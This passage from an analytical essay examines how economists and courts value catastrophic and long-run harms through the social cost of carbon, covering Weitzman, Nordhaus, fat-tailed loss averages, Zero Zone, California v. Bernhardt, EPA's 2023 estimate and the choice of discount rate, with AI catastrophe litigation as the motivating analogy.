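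He did not conclude that governments should abandon cost-benefit analysis, and he admitted that he did not know how much more caution the theorem called for. He advised judging each risk by how much people know about its extremes. Astronomers know a lot about asteroid orbits and past collisions, so they can be fairly confident that the chance of a large impact is small. He included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other possible disasters but didn't analyse them. By his test, an AI catastrophe would be among the harder cases, because it lacks past examples and an agreed theory that sets an upper limit on the damage.

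### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus, whose DICE model was one of the group's three, replied to Weitzman within months in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters but held that the conditions for the theorem "are limited". The interagency group quoted both economists' conclusions in 2010 and called for more research. Nordhaus developed his reply in a longer draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

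Nordhaus attacked the assumption that an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. On Weitzman's original assumptions, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit the Earth, even one in 10 to the millionth power. No society behaves that way. Nordhaus proposed treating the end of consumption as extremely bad rather than infinitely bad, as health economists do with individual deaths.

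He also argued that the theorem requires a very fat tail, not just a fat one. In his simplified version, the probability of consumption near some low level c is proportional to c^k, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. The utility of consumption is proportional to −c^(1−η), which falls steeply as c approaches zero. Expected utility, the sum of the products of the two, is finite only if k + 2 is greater than η. With η = 2.5 and k = 1.5 the total is finite, and with η = 3.5 and k = 1 it is infinite. Whether expected utility is finite therefore depends on k and η, which nobody can measure precisely.

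In the draft, Nordhaus mistakenly writes that the expected value of an extra unit of consumption, which is what Weitzman's theorem concerns, is also finite in the first of these examples. By his own condition, that requires k + 1 to be greater than η, but the two are equal in the example, so the expected value is infinite. Increasing k to 2 would fix the error. The general point still holds, but the example also shows how easily plausible assumptions can fail the condition.

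He argued that ancient climate records put a secure though rather high upper limit on climate sensitivity. He also looked at two databases of severe economic collapses and found that the tail was not fat enough to trigger the theorem. The databases are useful evidence about wars and depressions, but the people who compiled them lived in societies that had survived, so the data could not include a collapse that ended civilisation. Weitzman's argument is about events that the record is too short to contain.

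Perhaps the most useful point for a court in Nordhaus's reply is that the best policy can be well defined even when the expected loss is infinite. Weitzman's theorem includes a cost of uncertainty but no policy. If nothing can deflect the largest asteroids, for example, they have no bearing on what to spend on asteroid defence. A damages award likewise depends on the extra risk from the defendant's conduct, so the worst outcomes affect it only if the conduct changed their likelihood. If the conduct made them even slightly more likely, the court still faces the problem of valuing them.

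Nordhaus concluded that "no loaded gun of strong tail dominance" had turned up so far. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, conceded that his choice of mathematics was somewhat arbitrary but thought other versions would have much the same implications. Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the simple basic ideas than to the technical details.

Nordhaus seems right that the infinity comes from a questionable assumption about near-zero consumption. But his remedy of treating extinction as extremely but finitely bad also caps the loss, and he gave no way to find the right cap. Weitzman had already introduced a cap and complained that the answer depends on it, so Nordhaus's reply does little to address that complaint.

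### Damage functions beyond the evidence

In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), the MIT economist Robert Pindyck argued that the models' damage functions had no basis in theory or data, and that the models provided no information about the likelihood or cost of a catastrophe. His position also differed from Weitzman's. In a 2009 paper, he had found that high-impact risks usually added only a modest amount to what people should pay for climate policy. But that paper used a gamma distribution for climate sensitivity, which has a thin tail by Weitzman's definition, so the modest result is not very surprising.

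The interagency group had already conceded part of this criticism. It said that data linking physical changes to economic losses were scarce, and that short of a research programme it could find no better approach than the modellers' own judgment. Modellers typically estimated damage at moderate warming, around 2.5°C in DICE, and then assumed that damage grows as some power of temperature. DICE uses a power of 2, while PAGE draws the power at random from between 1 and 3.

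That power greatly affects the estimated loss at high temperatures. Suppose that 2.5°C of warming costs 2 percent of world output. At 10°C the loss would be 8 percent if the power is 1, 32 percent if it is 2, and 128 percent, more than the world produces, if it is 3. No one has observed an economy at 10°C of warming, so there is no direct way to check which curve is right.

The models disagreed at low temperatures too. The group found that FUND's damages from modest warming were well below PAGE's 5th percentile, while DICE's were about level with PAGE's 95th. *Understanding the Social Cost of Carbon*, a later technical assessment of the three models, describes "significant variation across models" in structure, behaviour and results. It also concludes that the federal values are hard to interpret because each combines so many regions, kinds of damage and scenarios.

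The usual defence of the estimate is that a rough published number is better than one hidden inside a decision. The group wrote that, despite serious limits, its estimates could help agencies weigh the benefits of their rules. An agency that leaves carbon out of its analysis in effect values it at zero, as the fuel economy case had shown. Before 2010 the agencies had been using figures from $0 to $68 for much the same harm. Publishing one method made their decisions more consistent. It also let critics challenge specific assumptions, as Pindyck did with the damage functions the modellers had written down.

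The defence works best for the part of the estimate that rests on moderate warming. At a 3 percent discount rate, about 55 percent of the DICE value came from years with warming of 3°C or less, and at 5 percent, about 80 percent did. Even if the curve beyond 3°C was guesswork, much of the $21 did not depend on it, and an agency using $21 was probably closer to the truth than one using zero. An explicit figure that comes entirely from the tail is still easier to criticise than a hidden one, but it may be no closer to the truth.

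### One figure from a fat tail

A small example shows when a single figure is defensible. Suppose an accident always costs at least $1 billion, and the chance that it costs more than $x billion is x^(−a), where a determines how quickly large losses become rare. A loss ten times larger is a hundred times less likely to be exceeded if a = 2, ten times less likely if a = 1, and only about three times less likely if a = 0.5.

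Now suppose an expert has to state the average loss and assumes that no accident can cost more than M billion dollars. The average is the guaranteed first billion plus the chance of reaching each further one:

average = 1 + ∫ x^(−a) dx, from x = 1 to M

This equals 2 − 1/M when a = 2, 1 + ln M when a = 1, and 2√M − 1 when a = 0.5. The table gives the results in billions of dollars. The 95th percentiles assume the higher cap.

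| a | Chance of exceeding $100 billion | 95th percentile | Average, losses capped at 100 | Average, losses capped at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 5.6 | 10.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 10 | 400 | 19 | 199 |

When a = 2, the cap hardly changes the average loss. Two experts could disagree about whether the worst possible accident would cost $100 billion or $10 trillion and still both testify that the average is about $2 billion, so nobody has to settle which worst case is right.

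When a = 1, each tenfold increase in the cap adds another $2.3 billion to the average, because losses become rarer exactly as fast as they become larger. Two experts could therefore estimate averages of $5.6 billion and $10.2 billion while agreeing completely about every accident below $100 billion. When a = 0.5, the average depends mostly on the cap, and raising the cap a hundredfold raises the average about tenfold. Without a cap, the average is infinite in both cases.

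Experts who disagree about the worst case could still agree on the 95th percentile, because with a = 1 it is $20 billion whether the cap is $100 billion or $10 trillion. Like the group's $65, it is stable because it does not depend on how bad the worst 5 percent of outcomes are. The average can also exceed it. With a = 0.5 and a cap of $1,000 trillion, the average is about $2 trillion, five times the 95th percentile.

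The example makes large losses easier to predict than they are in real life, because a single rule covers small and large losses alike. A long record of small accidents would be enough to estimate a, and with it the chance of large losses. But an AI catastrophe might come about in a completely different way from the failures that disable a hospital's computers. In that case, even a thousand hospital cases would be little help in estimating how fast the largest losses become rare.

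Anyone who gives a court one figure for such a loss is also assuming a cap on the loss and a rate at which larger losses become rarer, whether or not they say so. The hospital example makes such a choice by setting the disaster at $10 trillion, and a cross-examiner could ask why larger losses get no weight. The expert could answer with a table showing how the result changes under different assumptions, much as the interagency group published four values, but a verdict has to name one sum. A legislature or court could fix the cap in advance as a matter of policy, which would at least stop each side from choosing its own. The rate would still have to be chosen. With the cap fixed at $10 trillion, the average in this example still ranges from $2 billion to $199 billion, depending on a.

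## Zero Zone and California v. Bernhardt: how courts review a contested estimate

The interagency group's values came before a federal appeals court in *Zero Zone, Inc. v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2016). Zero Zone, a small manufacturer, and two trade associations challenged the stricter energy limits that the department had set in March 2014 for commercial refrigeration equipment, such as supermarket display cases. The Seventh Circuit upheld the limits. In *California v. Bernhardt* (2020), a federal district judge threw out an agency's repeal of a methane rule, partly because the agency had replaced the group's estimate with a much lower one of its own. Both courts applied arbitrary-and-capricious review, so they asked whether each agency had reasoned properly and did not decide what a ton of greenhouse gas costs the world.

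### The refrigerator standards

The 1975 energy statute behind the fuel economy standards also covers commercial refrigerators. It requires efficiency limits that are technologically feasible and "economically justified". The Department of Energy compared five levels of strictness, proposed the second strictest, and adopted the third strictest after public comment. It estimated that consumers would gain a net $4.93 billion to $11.74 billion and that manufacturers would lose $93.9 million to $165 million. It also used the interagency group's values to count the climate harm that the energy savings would avoid.

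The manufacturers argued that the statute did not let the department consider the environment. The Seventh Circuit disagreed. The statute requires the department to weigh the need for national energy conservation, and the court agreed with the department that environmental benefits are part of that need. The judges had "no doubt" that Congress intended this. They added in a footnote that two other clauses, on economic impact and on any other relevant factors, would probably have been enough to allow it.

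This part of the ruling may be less secure today. The law firm Foley Hoag described the opinion as mostly an exercise in *Chevron* deference, the doctrine under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Holland & Knight (2026) describes a later dispute over efficiency standards for gas appliances, in which the Supreme Court told the D.C. Circuit to reconsider a ruling for the department. The gas industry had argued that the lower court deferred too much to the department's reading of the same 1975 statute, and the government changed its position and agreed that the reading was wrong. But *Loper Bright* concerns the meaning of statutes, and courts still defer to agencies on facts and technical judgments, as they did when upholding the carbon estimate itself.

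The Chamber of Commerce attacked the estimate in a letter with three complaints: the government had not disclosed who worked on the estimate, nobody had peer reviewed the inputs to the models, and the damage functions were arbitrary. Pindyck made much the same criticism of the damage functions in 2013. The department replied that it knew the estimate had limitations, and it cited letters from supporters, the group's 2010 report and a White House bulletin on peer review. The court dealt with the matter in one paragraph, acknowledging that the department had not answered the Chamber's specific points but holding that a general reply was enough.

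The court had much more evidence when it reviewed the department's engineering model, which predicted how much energy a refrigerator would use. The department had bought refrigerators, taken them apart, and checked the predictions against test results. The judges said they would reject a model only if it bore "no rational relationship to the reality it purports to represent" or if the agency failed to defend it fully. The court examined the carbon estimate less closely, even though nobody can run a comparable check on climate losses in 2200.

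One trade association also complained that the department had compared 30 years of costs with centuries of climate benefits. The department answered that it had counted costs and emission cuts over the same years. If an efficient freezer avoids a ton of emissions in its tenth year, the value of that ton includes all the harm it would have done later, discounted back to the tenth year. This answer is sound because the harm from a ton does last that long. The manufacturers wanted lasting harm to displaced workers counted too. The department expected total employment to recover in the long run, and the court deferred to that judgment.

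Last, the manufacturers objected that the department had compared worldwide carbon benefits with national costs, although the statute refers to "national" conservation. The department answered that carbon released in the United States affects the climate everywhere. The court found this reasonable and noted that the manufacturers had not identified any worldwide cost that the department left out. A better-prepared challenger might have identified one, such as a cost to foreign suppliers.

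The Seventh Circuit held that the department's choice of carbon value was "neither arbitrary nor capricious", without finding that the value was correct. It might well have upheld a value half or twice as large on the same reasoning. The carbon value probably did not decide the outcome. The consumers' net gain was at least 30 times the manufacturers' loss, so the standard would probably have looked worthwhile without any climate benefit.

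### The 2017 order and the domestic-only values

In March 2017 President Trump signed Executive Order 13783, which disbanded the interagency group and withdrew its documents. Agencies could still price greenhouse gases, but the order required them to follow Circular A-4, the White House guidance on cost-benefit analysis, including on domestic versus international effects and on discount rates. Under the circular, agencies should focus on costs and benefits to people in the United States, report any effects abroad separately, and show results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent. Agencies responded with "interim" values that counted only domestic harm.

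At a 3 percent discount rate, the domestic values were about one-seventh of the worldwide ones, implying that about 14 percent of the estimated harm fell inside the United States. On that basis, the interagency group's 2016 estimate for a ton emitted in 2020, $42 in 2007 dollars, would fall to about $6. In 2010, the group had suggested a rough range of 7 to 23 percent for the domestic share.

The 7 percent discount rate reduced the figure again, to about $1 a ton, because carbon dioxide does most of its harm far in the future. An agency could then report a range from $1 to about $6 or $7 a ton and truthfully say that it had priced carbon.

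### The repeal of the methane rule

The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), part of the Interior Department, oversees oil and gas production on federal land. Operators there often burn off natural gas that comes up with the oil, or release it unburned. Between 2009 and 2015 they disposed of 462 billion cubic feet this way, enough to supply 6.2 million households for a year. Unburned gas is mostly methane, a much stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide. In November 2016 BLM issued a rule requiring operators to capture a rising share of the gas and to find and repair leaks.

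The 2017 order singled out this rule for review. BLM first tried to postpone parts of it, but a court stopped that in October 2017. BLM then tried to suspend the main requirements for a year, but another judge blocked that in *Sierra Club v. Zinke* (2018). In September 2018 BLM repealed most of the rule.

BLM had priced the benefits of the 2016 rule with the interagency group's worldwide social cost of methane, which applies the method for carbon dioxide to a ton of methane. For the repeal it used an interim domestic value. The court's opinion gives BLM's estimates for ten years in each case:

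| | 2016 rule | 2018 repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Industry and government costs | $1.2–1.5 billion added | $1.36–1.63 billion saved |
| Captured gas | $603–764 million gained | $559–734 million lost |
| Harm from methane | $1.6–1.9 billion avoided | $66–259 million added |
| Net benefit | $740 million–$1 billion | $720 million–$1.08 billion |

Within two years, BLM had found that the rule would leave the country up to $1 billion better off and that repealing it would produce a similar gain. The first two rows hardly changed, and BLM attributed most of the difference to the methane value. If the last column used the 2016 methane figures, the repeal would have shown a net loss of roughly $0.5 billion to $1.3 billion.

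E&E News' *Trump slashed the social cost of carbon. A judge noticed* reports that the new approach made the effects of methane look 25 times smaller. The low end of the 2018 range matches that reduction, and the high end is about a seventh of the 2016 figure. These probably correspond to the 7 and 3 percent discount rates. Methane breaks down in the air within about a decade, so more of its harm comes early, and a high discount rate reduces the estimated value of its harm less than that of carbon dioxide's.

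### Why the judge rejected the new value

BLM argued that the executive order had required the change, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed. She wrote that the order had withdrawn the group's documents but "did not and could not erase the scientific and economic facts" behind them. The order also did not direct agencies to ignore harm abroad. Circular A-4 requires a domestic analysis and makes a worldwide one optional, and the 1993 order on cost-benefit analysis calls for agencies to assess "all costs and benefits".

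BLM also asked for the deference that courts usually give to technical experts. The judge saw no reason to defer, because BLM had conceded that the social cost of methane was outside its expertise and had argued that the law gave it no authority to consider climate harm.

She began her criticism of the value itself with BLM's admission that the figure might understate the American share of the damage. It left out harm to 8 million Americans living abroad, including thousands of military personnel, and to billions of dollars of property that American companies own in other countries. It also ignored losses that would reach the United States through trade, migration and political instability. A government concerned only with harm to Americans would still want to count these losses.

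The judge also drew on economists. Pindyck had little faith in the models' damage functions, but he had told BLM that its domestic approach was wrong and that the full international value was the most justifiable. Nordhaus had written that there was little agreement on how the harm divides among regions. The National Academies had concluded in 2017 that existing models could not support a credible domestic figure because they left out the ways damage abroad affects the United States.

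The repeal would have failed even if the judge had accepted the methane value, because she also rejected BLM's new definition of "waste," its reliance on state rules and its environmental review. Under the new definition, an operator need not capture gas if doing so costs more than the gas is worth. Resources' *The Trump Administration's Regulatory Repeal Agenda Faces Another Setback* points out that the argument for this definition generally fails once the calculation includes harm from pollution.

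Industry advocates quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Court's Ruling Against Trump Elevates Debate on Climate Metric* (2020) said that she had substituted her own judgment for the agency's. This criticism is weak on the omissions, because BLM had admitted most of them. It is stronger against her statement that economists had "soundly rejected" a purely domestic focus. Economists can show that a domestic estimate is inaccurate, but they cannot settle whether an American agency should consider harm to foreigners.

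### Domestic or worldwide harm

A small example shows the case for counting only domestic harm. Suppose a rule costs American businesses and their customers $20 for every ton of carbon dioxide it prevents. Each ton does $49 of harm worldwide, of which $7 falls in the United States. The rule's worldwide benefits exceed its costs, but on these figures it leaves Americans $13 worse off per ton. An official acting under a statute that Congress passed for the benefit of Americans can reasonably ask who authorised that transfer. Comparing worldwide benefits with only domestic costs also looks lopsided, as the refrigerator manufacturers complained.

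The reply about spillovers is that $7 is too low even if only American welfare counts. If a drought abroad closes an American company's factory or raises the price of its supplies, the loss is American, and so is harm to American citizens living abroad. It is unclear how much these losses would add. The National Academies found that the models could not measure them, which is little help in choosing a better number.

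A second reply is that other countries may reciprocate if the United States counts worldwide harm. Suppose seven countries each suffer $7 of harm from every ton emitted, and each can prevent one ton of its own emissions for $20. If every government counts only domestic harm, none acts, and each country suffers $49 of harm from the seven tons. If they all count worldwide harm, each pays $20 and avoids the $49. But a country that acts alone pays $20 to save itself $7. The argument therefore depends on how other governments would respond to American policy, which climate models cannot predict.

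Someone can also hold that harm to foreigners matters for its own sake, which would justify the worldwide value even if no other country reciprocated. Whether an agency may act on that moral position depends on the statute. A commentary on *Bernhardt* published by the American College of Environmental Lawyers, though it showed little sympathy for the Trump administration, suggested that conservative judges might treat the choice between domestic and worldwide harm as one of policy rather than science.

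Neither decision rules out that view. The Seventh Circuit allowed the worldwide value without requiring it. Gonzalez Rogers found BLM's domestic value defective "even if it were permissible" to consider only domestic harm, so her ruling does not bar a better domestic estimate. In a damages case, other law sets the limits on whose harm counts, particularly for punitive awards.

### The rule after the ruling

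The July 2020 decision revived the 2016 rule but delayed its return by 90 days, according to NRDC's *Court Rejects Trump Administration Effort to Roll Back Methane Rule*, a statement from one of the plaintiffs. Before that delay ended, a federal judge in Wyoming struck down most of the rule on October 8 in *Wyoming v. Department of the Interior*, a case that opponents had filed in 2016. He held that BLM had used its waste-prevention power to regulate air pollution, and he faulted the agency for failing to consider the rule's domestic costs and benefits separately. The Climate Litigation Database dates the final judgment against the repeal to October 29, when little of the rule was left for the California plaintiffs to have reinstated. BLM issued a new waste rule in 2024.

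Within three months, one judge had faulted BLM for relying on a domestic value and another had faulted it for not reporting one. An agency could have satisfied both by publishing a sound domestic estimate beside the worldwide one, as Circular A-4 allows, but the California judge had accepted evidence that no sound domestic estimate was yet possible.

### A refusal that survived

Four months before *California v. Bernhardt*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana let the Interior Department omit any estimate of the social cost of carbon. The case, *350 Montana v. Bernhardt* (2020), was the second round of the Bull Mountains coal mine dispute. The same court had ruled the other way in 2017, but the department's new study defended the omission by citing five academic publications and a BLM report on how indeterminate such estimates were. The court held that the environmental review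 statute does not require an agency to consider information that will not help it decide, and cited four other decisions in support, including the D.C. Circuit's on the Cove Point gas terminal. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit did not require the metric either.

The Montana court treated two other risks from the mine very differently. The plaintiffs said that more coal trains would kill more grizzly bears. The record contained counts of past deaths but nothing about how the risk changes with traffic, beyond the obvious point that more trains mean more collisions, and the court let the department leave the bears out. It did not let the department leave out derailments. A study of a proposed coal port in Washington State had used a simple formula:

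accidents per year = length of track × trains per year × accident rate

The accident rate in that study was about two per million miles of train travel. The expansion would keep 3.6 coal trains running each day for nine more years. On a hypothetical 100-mile stretch of track, those trains would travel about 131,000 miles a year and have an accident roughly once every four years. The court held that an agency must describe a remote but potentially severe harm if it can do so without guesswork, as it plainly could for derailments.

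An AI catastrophe estimate is probably closer to the bear example than to the derailment one, where the experts had a published rate and a count of trains. A plaintiff can easily argue that more careless conduct means more risk, but there is no agreed rate at which careless releases of AI systems lead to catastrophes.

### What the judges asked about the numbers

In these cases the judges spent little time on the arithmetic. They asked whether the public could see how the agency had reached its result, and Gonzalez Rogers was strict about this. BLM had defended the repeal partly with a spreadsheet about low-producing wells, which it released only when the plaintiffs asked. She held that BLM had unlawfully denied the public a chance to comment. The Seventh Circuit was less concerned that the government had not named the people behind the carbon estimate, and was satisfied that the department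 had responded to the Chamber's general concerns.

Peer review helped agencies defend their estimates, although no court required it. BLM argued, correctly, that the law did not require it and that the domestic value came from the same reviewed models as the worldwide one. But BLM had produced its version in a few months, without outside review, and explained it in six pages. The judge contrasted this with the interagency group's years of work, which she wrongly said began under George W. Bush, and called the group's estimate the best available science. In 2013 the Chamber of Commerce had complained that the inputs to that estimate had never been peer reviewed, and in 2016 the Seventh Circuit upheld the estimate without deciding whether this was true.

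The judges also compared the number with the agency's own evidence. BLM had used some of the group's modelling but disregarded its warning that there were no good methods for estimating domestic damage, and Gonzalez Rogers held that it could not do so without a reason. In Montana, by contrast, the department's sources supported its claim that the estimate was too uncertain to use.

Finally, an agency that abandoned an earlier number had to explain why. BLM had adopted the worldwide value only two years before and had no new science to justify dropping it, a disadvantage the Energy Department never faced. BLM promised a better domestic estimate but had not produced one almost two years later. The need to explain a change favours whichever official number comes first, whether or not it is accurate.

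An estimate can do well on all of these questions and still be wrong by a factor of ten. Neither court's discussion of the estimate examined how the models handled catastrophe, which Weitzman and Nordhaus could not agree on. A plaintiff in an AI case would also lack an established official figure. An expert's catastrophe estimate, prepared in a few months for one lawsuit and reviewed by no one outside it, would resemble BLM's interim value more than the earlier value that BLM replaced.

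## The $190 estimate of 2023 and the choice of discount rate

In November 2023 EPA published new carbon values alongside a rule on methane from oil and gas operations. Its central value for a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 was $190, up from the interagency group's $51, a stopgap from 2021 that relied on the group's old models. Both figures are in 2020 dollars.

EPA calculated a value at each of three discount rates. The rates change over time, so the percentages in the table are averages over the first ten years.

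| Year of emission | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $120 | $190 | $340 |
| 2030 | $140 | $230 | $380 |
| 2050 | $200 | $310 | $480 |

Only the discounting differs within each row. Cutting the rate from 2.5 to 1.5 percent nearly triples the estimated cost of a ton emitted in 2020. Later tons cost more because they add to a climate already under greater stress, and because people in a richer future would pay more to avoid the damage.

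### What EPA replaced

The interagency group had used five projections of growth and emissions, weighted equally. EPA used a large set of projections from Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, which combined statistical models with expert judgment and attached probabilities to the results. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) used the same set. In the median projection, world population peaks at 11 billion around 2130 and falls to 7.3 billion by 2300, but the 5th to 95th percentile range for 2300 is 2.8 billion to 21 billion. Income per person grows by an average of between 0.17 and 2.7 percent a year through 2300, which would make people about 1.6 times as rich as in 2020 at the low end and more than 1,700 times as rich at the high end.

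EPA adopted a simple climate model called FaIR, which reproduces the behaviour of much larger ones. The climate models in earlier estimates had reacted too slowly to emissions.

EPA also replaced all three damage functions. The new ones came from the Climate Impact Lab, a research group; the model that Rennert and colleagues had built; and a statistical summary of published damage studies. At a 2 percent discount rate, they gave $233, $219 and $238, respectively, for a ton emitted in 2030, and EPA weighted them equally.

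That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the two modules attribute the harm to different sources. The Climate Impact Lab's module estimated the harm per ton of carbon dioxide at $4 for agriculture, $179 for health and $47 for lost labour productivity. Rennert and colleagues' module estimated $103 for agriculture and $104 for health, and left out labour productivity. Two experts who reach the same total this way disagree about most of the harm a ton of carbon dioxide does.

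Rennert and colleagues estimated the cost of a ton emitted in 2020 at $185, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of $44 to $413. Their figure doesn't independently confirm EPA's $190, because EPA used their damage functions for one of its three modules, used the same projections, climate model and discounting method, and employed three of the paper's authors.

### The peer review

An outside panel finished reviewing EPA's draft in May 2023, and EPA published the comments with its replies (EPA 2023). The economist Maureen Cropper called the draft a "huge advance" and its conclusions sound. Another reviewer, quoted in the final report, considered the discounting method the biggest improvement.

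Karen Fisher-Vanden was more critical. She wrote that the omissions could move the estimate in either direction, and that following the National Academies' advice did not adequately justify every choice. She thought estimates of damage in the far future were very likely to be inaccurate, and that it was hard to tell whether they were too high or too low. She also pointed out that some of the people behind the Academies' recommendations had gone on to produce the new estimates. One of her fellow reviewers had also sat on the Academies committee.

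Catherine Kling objected that the draft lacked the detail needed for careful technical review. She also criticised EPA for calling its estimates "conservative", arguing that cost-benefit analysis needs an average estimate, not a deliberately low one. EPA removed the word and expanded its discussion of the gaps, but kept its core method. It still held that the estimates were probably too low, although Fisher-Vanden's point that omissions could bias them in either direction makes that harder to establish than EPA suggested.

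### How much of the increase came from the discount rate

EPA couldn't fully separate the effects of its changes, but it cited a recalculation by New York State. Lowering the constant discount rate in the old models from 3 to 2 percent, with nothing else changed, raised the value from $51 to $121. By that count, the lower rate accounts for about half of the $139 increase to $190, and the new projections, climate model, damage modules and discounting method together account for the rest.

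Rennert and colleagues did a similar calculation in a different order, starting from the 2016 version of Nordhaus's DICE model:

| Change | Value after the change | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $44 | – |
| New projections, climate model and discounting method, at 3% | $59 | 11% |
| New damage functions | $80 | 15% |
| Near-term discount rate lowered from 3% to 2% | $185 | 74% |

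Most of the gap between the shares of 50 and 74 percent comes from the order of the steps. The lower discount rate multiplied the estimate by 2.4 in New York's calculation and by 2.3 in that of Rennert and colleagues. But they lowered the rate last, after other changes had already raised the estimate, so the multiplication added more dollars. Had they lowered it first, with the same multiplier, the estimate would have risen from $44 to about $102, and that step would have accounted for 41 percent of the total increase.

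The multipliers are therefore a better summary than the shares. The lower discount rate more than doubled the estimate, and the new damage functions added about a third. For methane, the changes other than the discount rate lowered the value. The old method at a constant 2 percent gives $2,700 for a ton emitted in 2020, and EPA's new method gives $1,600.

### The Ramsey rule

The interagency group had picked constant rates. EPA instead linked the rate to economic growth with a formula that the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey derived in 1928:

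r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The pure rate of time preference, ρ (rho), is the yearly percentage by which people value well-being less simply because it comes later. The exponent η (eta), the same as in Weitzman's model, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people become richer. With η at 1.24, EPA's central figure, an extra dollar is worth about 42 percent as much to someone who has twice the consumption.

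The rule discounts a future loss because people may care less about later well-being and because later people may be richer, so that losing a dollar hurts them less. EPA chose ρ and η to fit evidence from interest rates, with a separate pair of values for each of its three near-term discount rates.

| Near-term rate | ρ | η | r if g = 0.5% | r if g = 1.45% | r if g = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
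| 2.5% | 0.46% | 1.42 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| 2.0% | 0.20% | 1.24 | 0.8% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 1.5% | 0.01% | 1.02 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3.1% |

Growth of about 1.45 percent a year reproduces the near-term rate in every row. If the economy shrinks, g is negative and the discount rate can also be negative, which makes a future loss count for more than the same loss today. Some years in EPA's runs have negative rates, mostly because the growth projections include long declines.

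The exponent η also expresses how much people dislike risk. The interagency group had dealt with risk partly by publishing a 95th percentile value, while EPA built risk into the average by giving more weight to damage in runs where people are poor. EPA conceded that some studies of risk-taking suggest an η between 2 and 10, well above its own. But raising η would also have made the formula discount more heavily for growth. EPA kept the lower value and noted that doing so probably undervalues reducing risk.

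### Why uncertain growth lowers the rate over time

Suppose growth will be either 0.5 or 2.4 percent a year forever, with equal probability. With EPA's central parameters, the discount rate is 0.82 percent with slow growth and 3.18 percent with fast growth, and the two average 2 percent. An analyst who doesn't know which growth rate will occur has to average the present values rather than the discount rates. The table shows this calculation for a $100 loss, with continuous compounding.

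| Years ahead | Value if growth is slow | Value if growth is fast | Average value | Single rate giving that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $92.10 | $72.80 | $82.50 | 1.93% |
| 100 | $44.00 | $4.20 | $24.10 | 1.42% |
| 200 | $19.40 | $0.20 | $9.80 | 1.16% |

After 200 years, the fast world contributes almost nothing to the average, so the average depends almost entirely on the slow world's rate. Economists call the rate in the last column the certainty-equivalent rate. It starts near 2 percent and falls toward 0.82 percent, even though the rate within each world is constant. At a constant 2 percent, the loss a century away would be worth about $13.50 instead of $24.10.

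The effective rate declines because growth stays slow in some of EPA's projections and fast in others. If good and bad years came at random and cancelled out, growth over a century would be fairly predictable and the rate would hardly fall.

EPA discounted each run's damages using that run's own growth rates, rather than applying one declining schedule to every run, because climate damage may itself depend on growth. If the largest losses come in runs where the world grows richer and so has more to lose, the higher discount rates in those runs lower the estimate, an effect a fixed schedule would miss.

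### The case for 3 and 7 percent

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Circular A-4, with its rates of 3 and 7 percent, in 2003. The lower rate represented the return to ordinary savers, and OMB based it on the average after-inflation return on ten-year Treasury securities from 1973 to 2002. The higher rate represented the return on private investment.

The argument for 7 percent is that money spent complying with a regulation could have been invested instead. If a company has to spend $1 million on pollution controls that it would otherwise have invested at 7 percent, the country gives up about $29 million in 50 years. If the climate benefit grows at 3 percent, the same $1 million yields only $4.4 million over that period. On this argument, an official who wants to help future people would do better to let the company invest the money and let them inherit the proceeds.

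But this assumes that someone keeps the proceeds invested and hands them to the people climate change harms, and no government has promised to do that. Also, not every regulation displaces investment dollar for dollar. EPA also pointed out that its models already measure climate damage as lost consumption, so the right rate is the one at which people trade consumption now against consumption later. OMB itself, as part of the Obama administration's interagency group, called 7 percent inappropriate for effects that span generations.

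The 30-year calculation that gave 3 percent in 2003 gives 2 percent for 1993 to 2022. Defenders of 3 percent can say that it came from what savers actually accepted and not from an official's moral views. That is a good reason to use market rates, and anyone who accepted 3 percent in 2003 for that reason should have accepted about 2 percent by 2023.

### The case for lower rates

EPA calculated real Treasury returns using three measures of expected inflation. The averages were 1.55, 1.62 and 1.98 percent for 1991 to 2020, and 2.12, 2.48 and 2.80 percent for 1973 to 2020. EPA gave more weight to the recent period because several studies had found that interest rates began a lasting fall in the 1990s. The longer period supports a rate of about 2.5 percent, which would lower the central value from $190 to $120.

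Other evidence clustered around 2 percent. Three surveys of economists and other experts each found a median of 2 percent, with means of 2.3 to 2.7 percent. Long property leases in Britain and Singapore implied a discount rate of 2.6 percent for claims a century away. Housing is a risky asset, so the rate for a safe one should be lower. The leases are valuable evidence because no safe bond lasts nearly as long as the effects of a ton of carbon dioxide.

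Interest rates have risen since EPA's data ended. OMB (2026) forecast that 30-year Treasury bonds would pay 4.1 percent in 2026, before adjusting for inflation. If inflation were at the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target, the real return would be about 2 percent, in line with EPA's central rate and far below 7 percent.

### Discounting future people

Some philosophers and economists object to basing the discount rate on market rates, because those come from the choices of people alive today, and people born in 2150 have no say in them. Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to count later generations' well-being for less simply because it comes later. In his formula, this means setting ρ to zero. In his 2006 review of climate economics for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern set ρ at 0.1 percent a year to account for the chance that humanity won't survive to experience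 the harm. That rate implies an almost 10 percent chance of extinction within a century.

Critics reply that a ρ near zero demands absurd sacrifices. In a simple model where capital earns a constant return r and nothing else drives growth, the plan that maximises total well-being saves this share of income:

s = (r − ρ) / (ηr)

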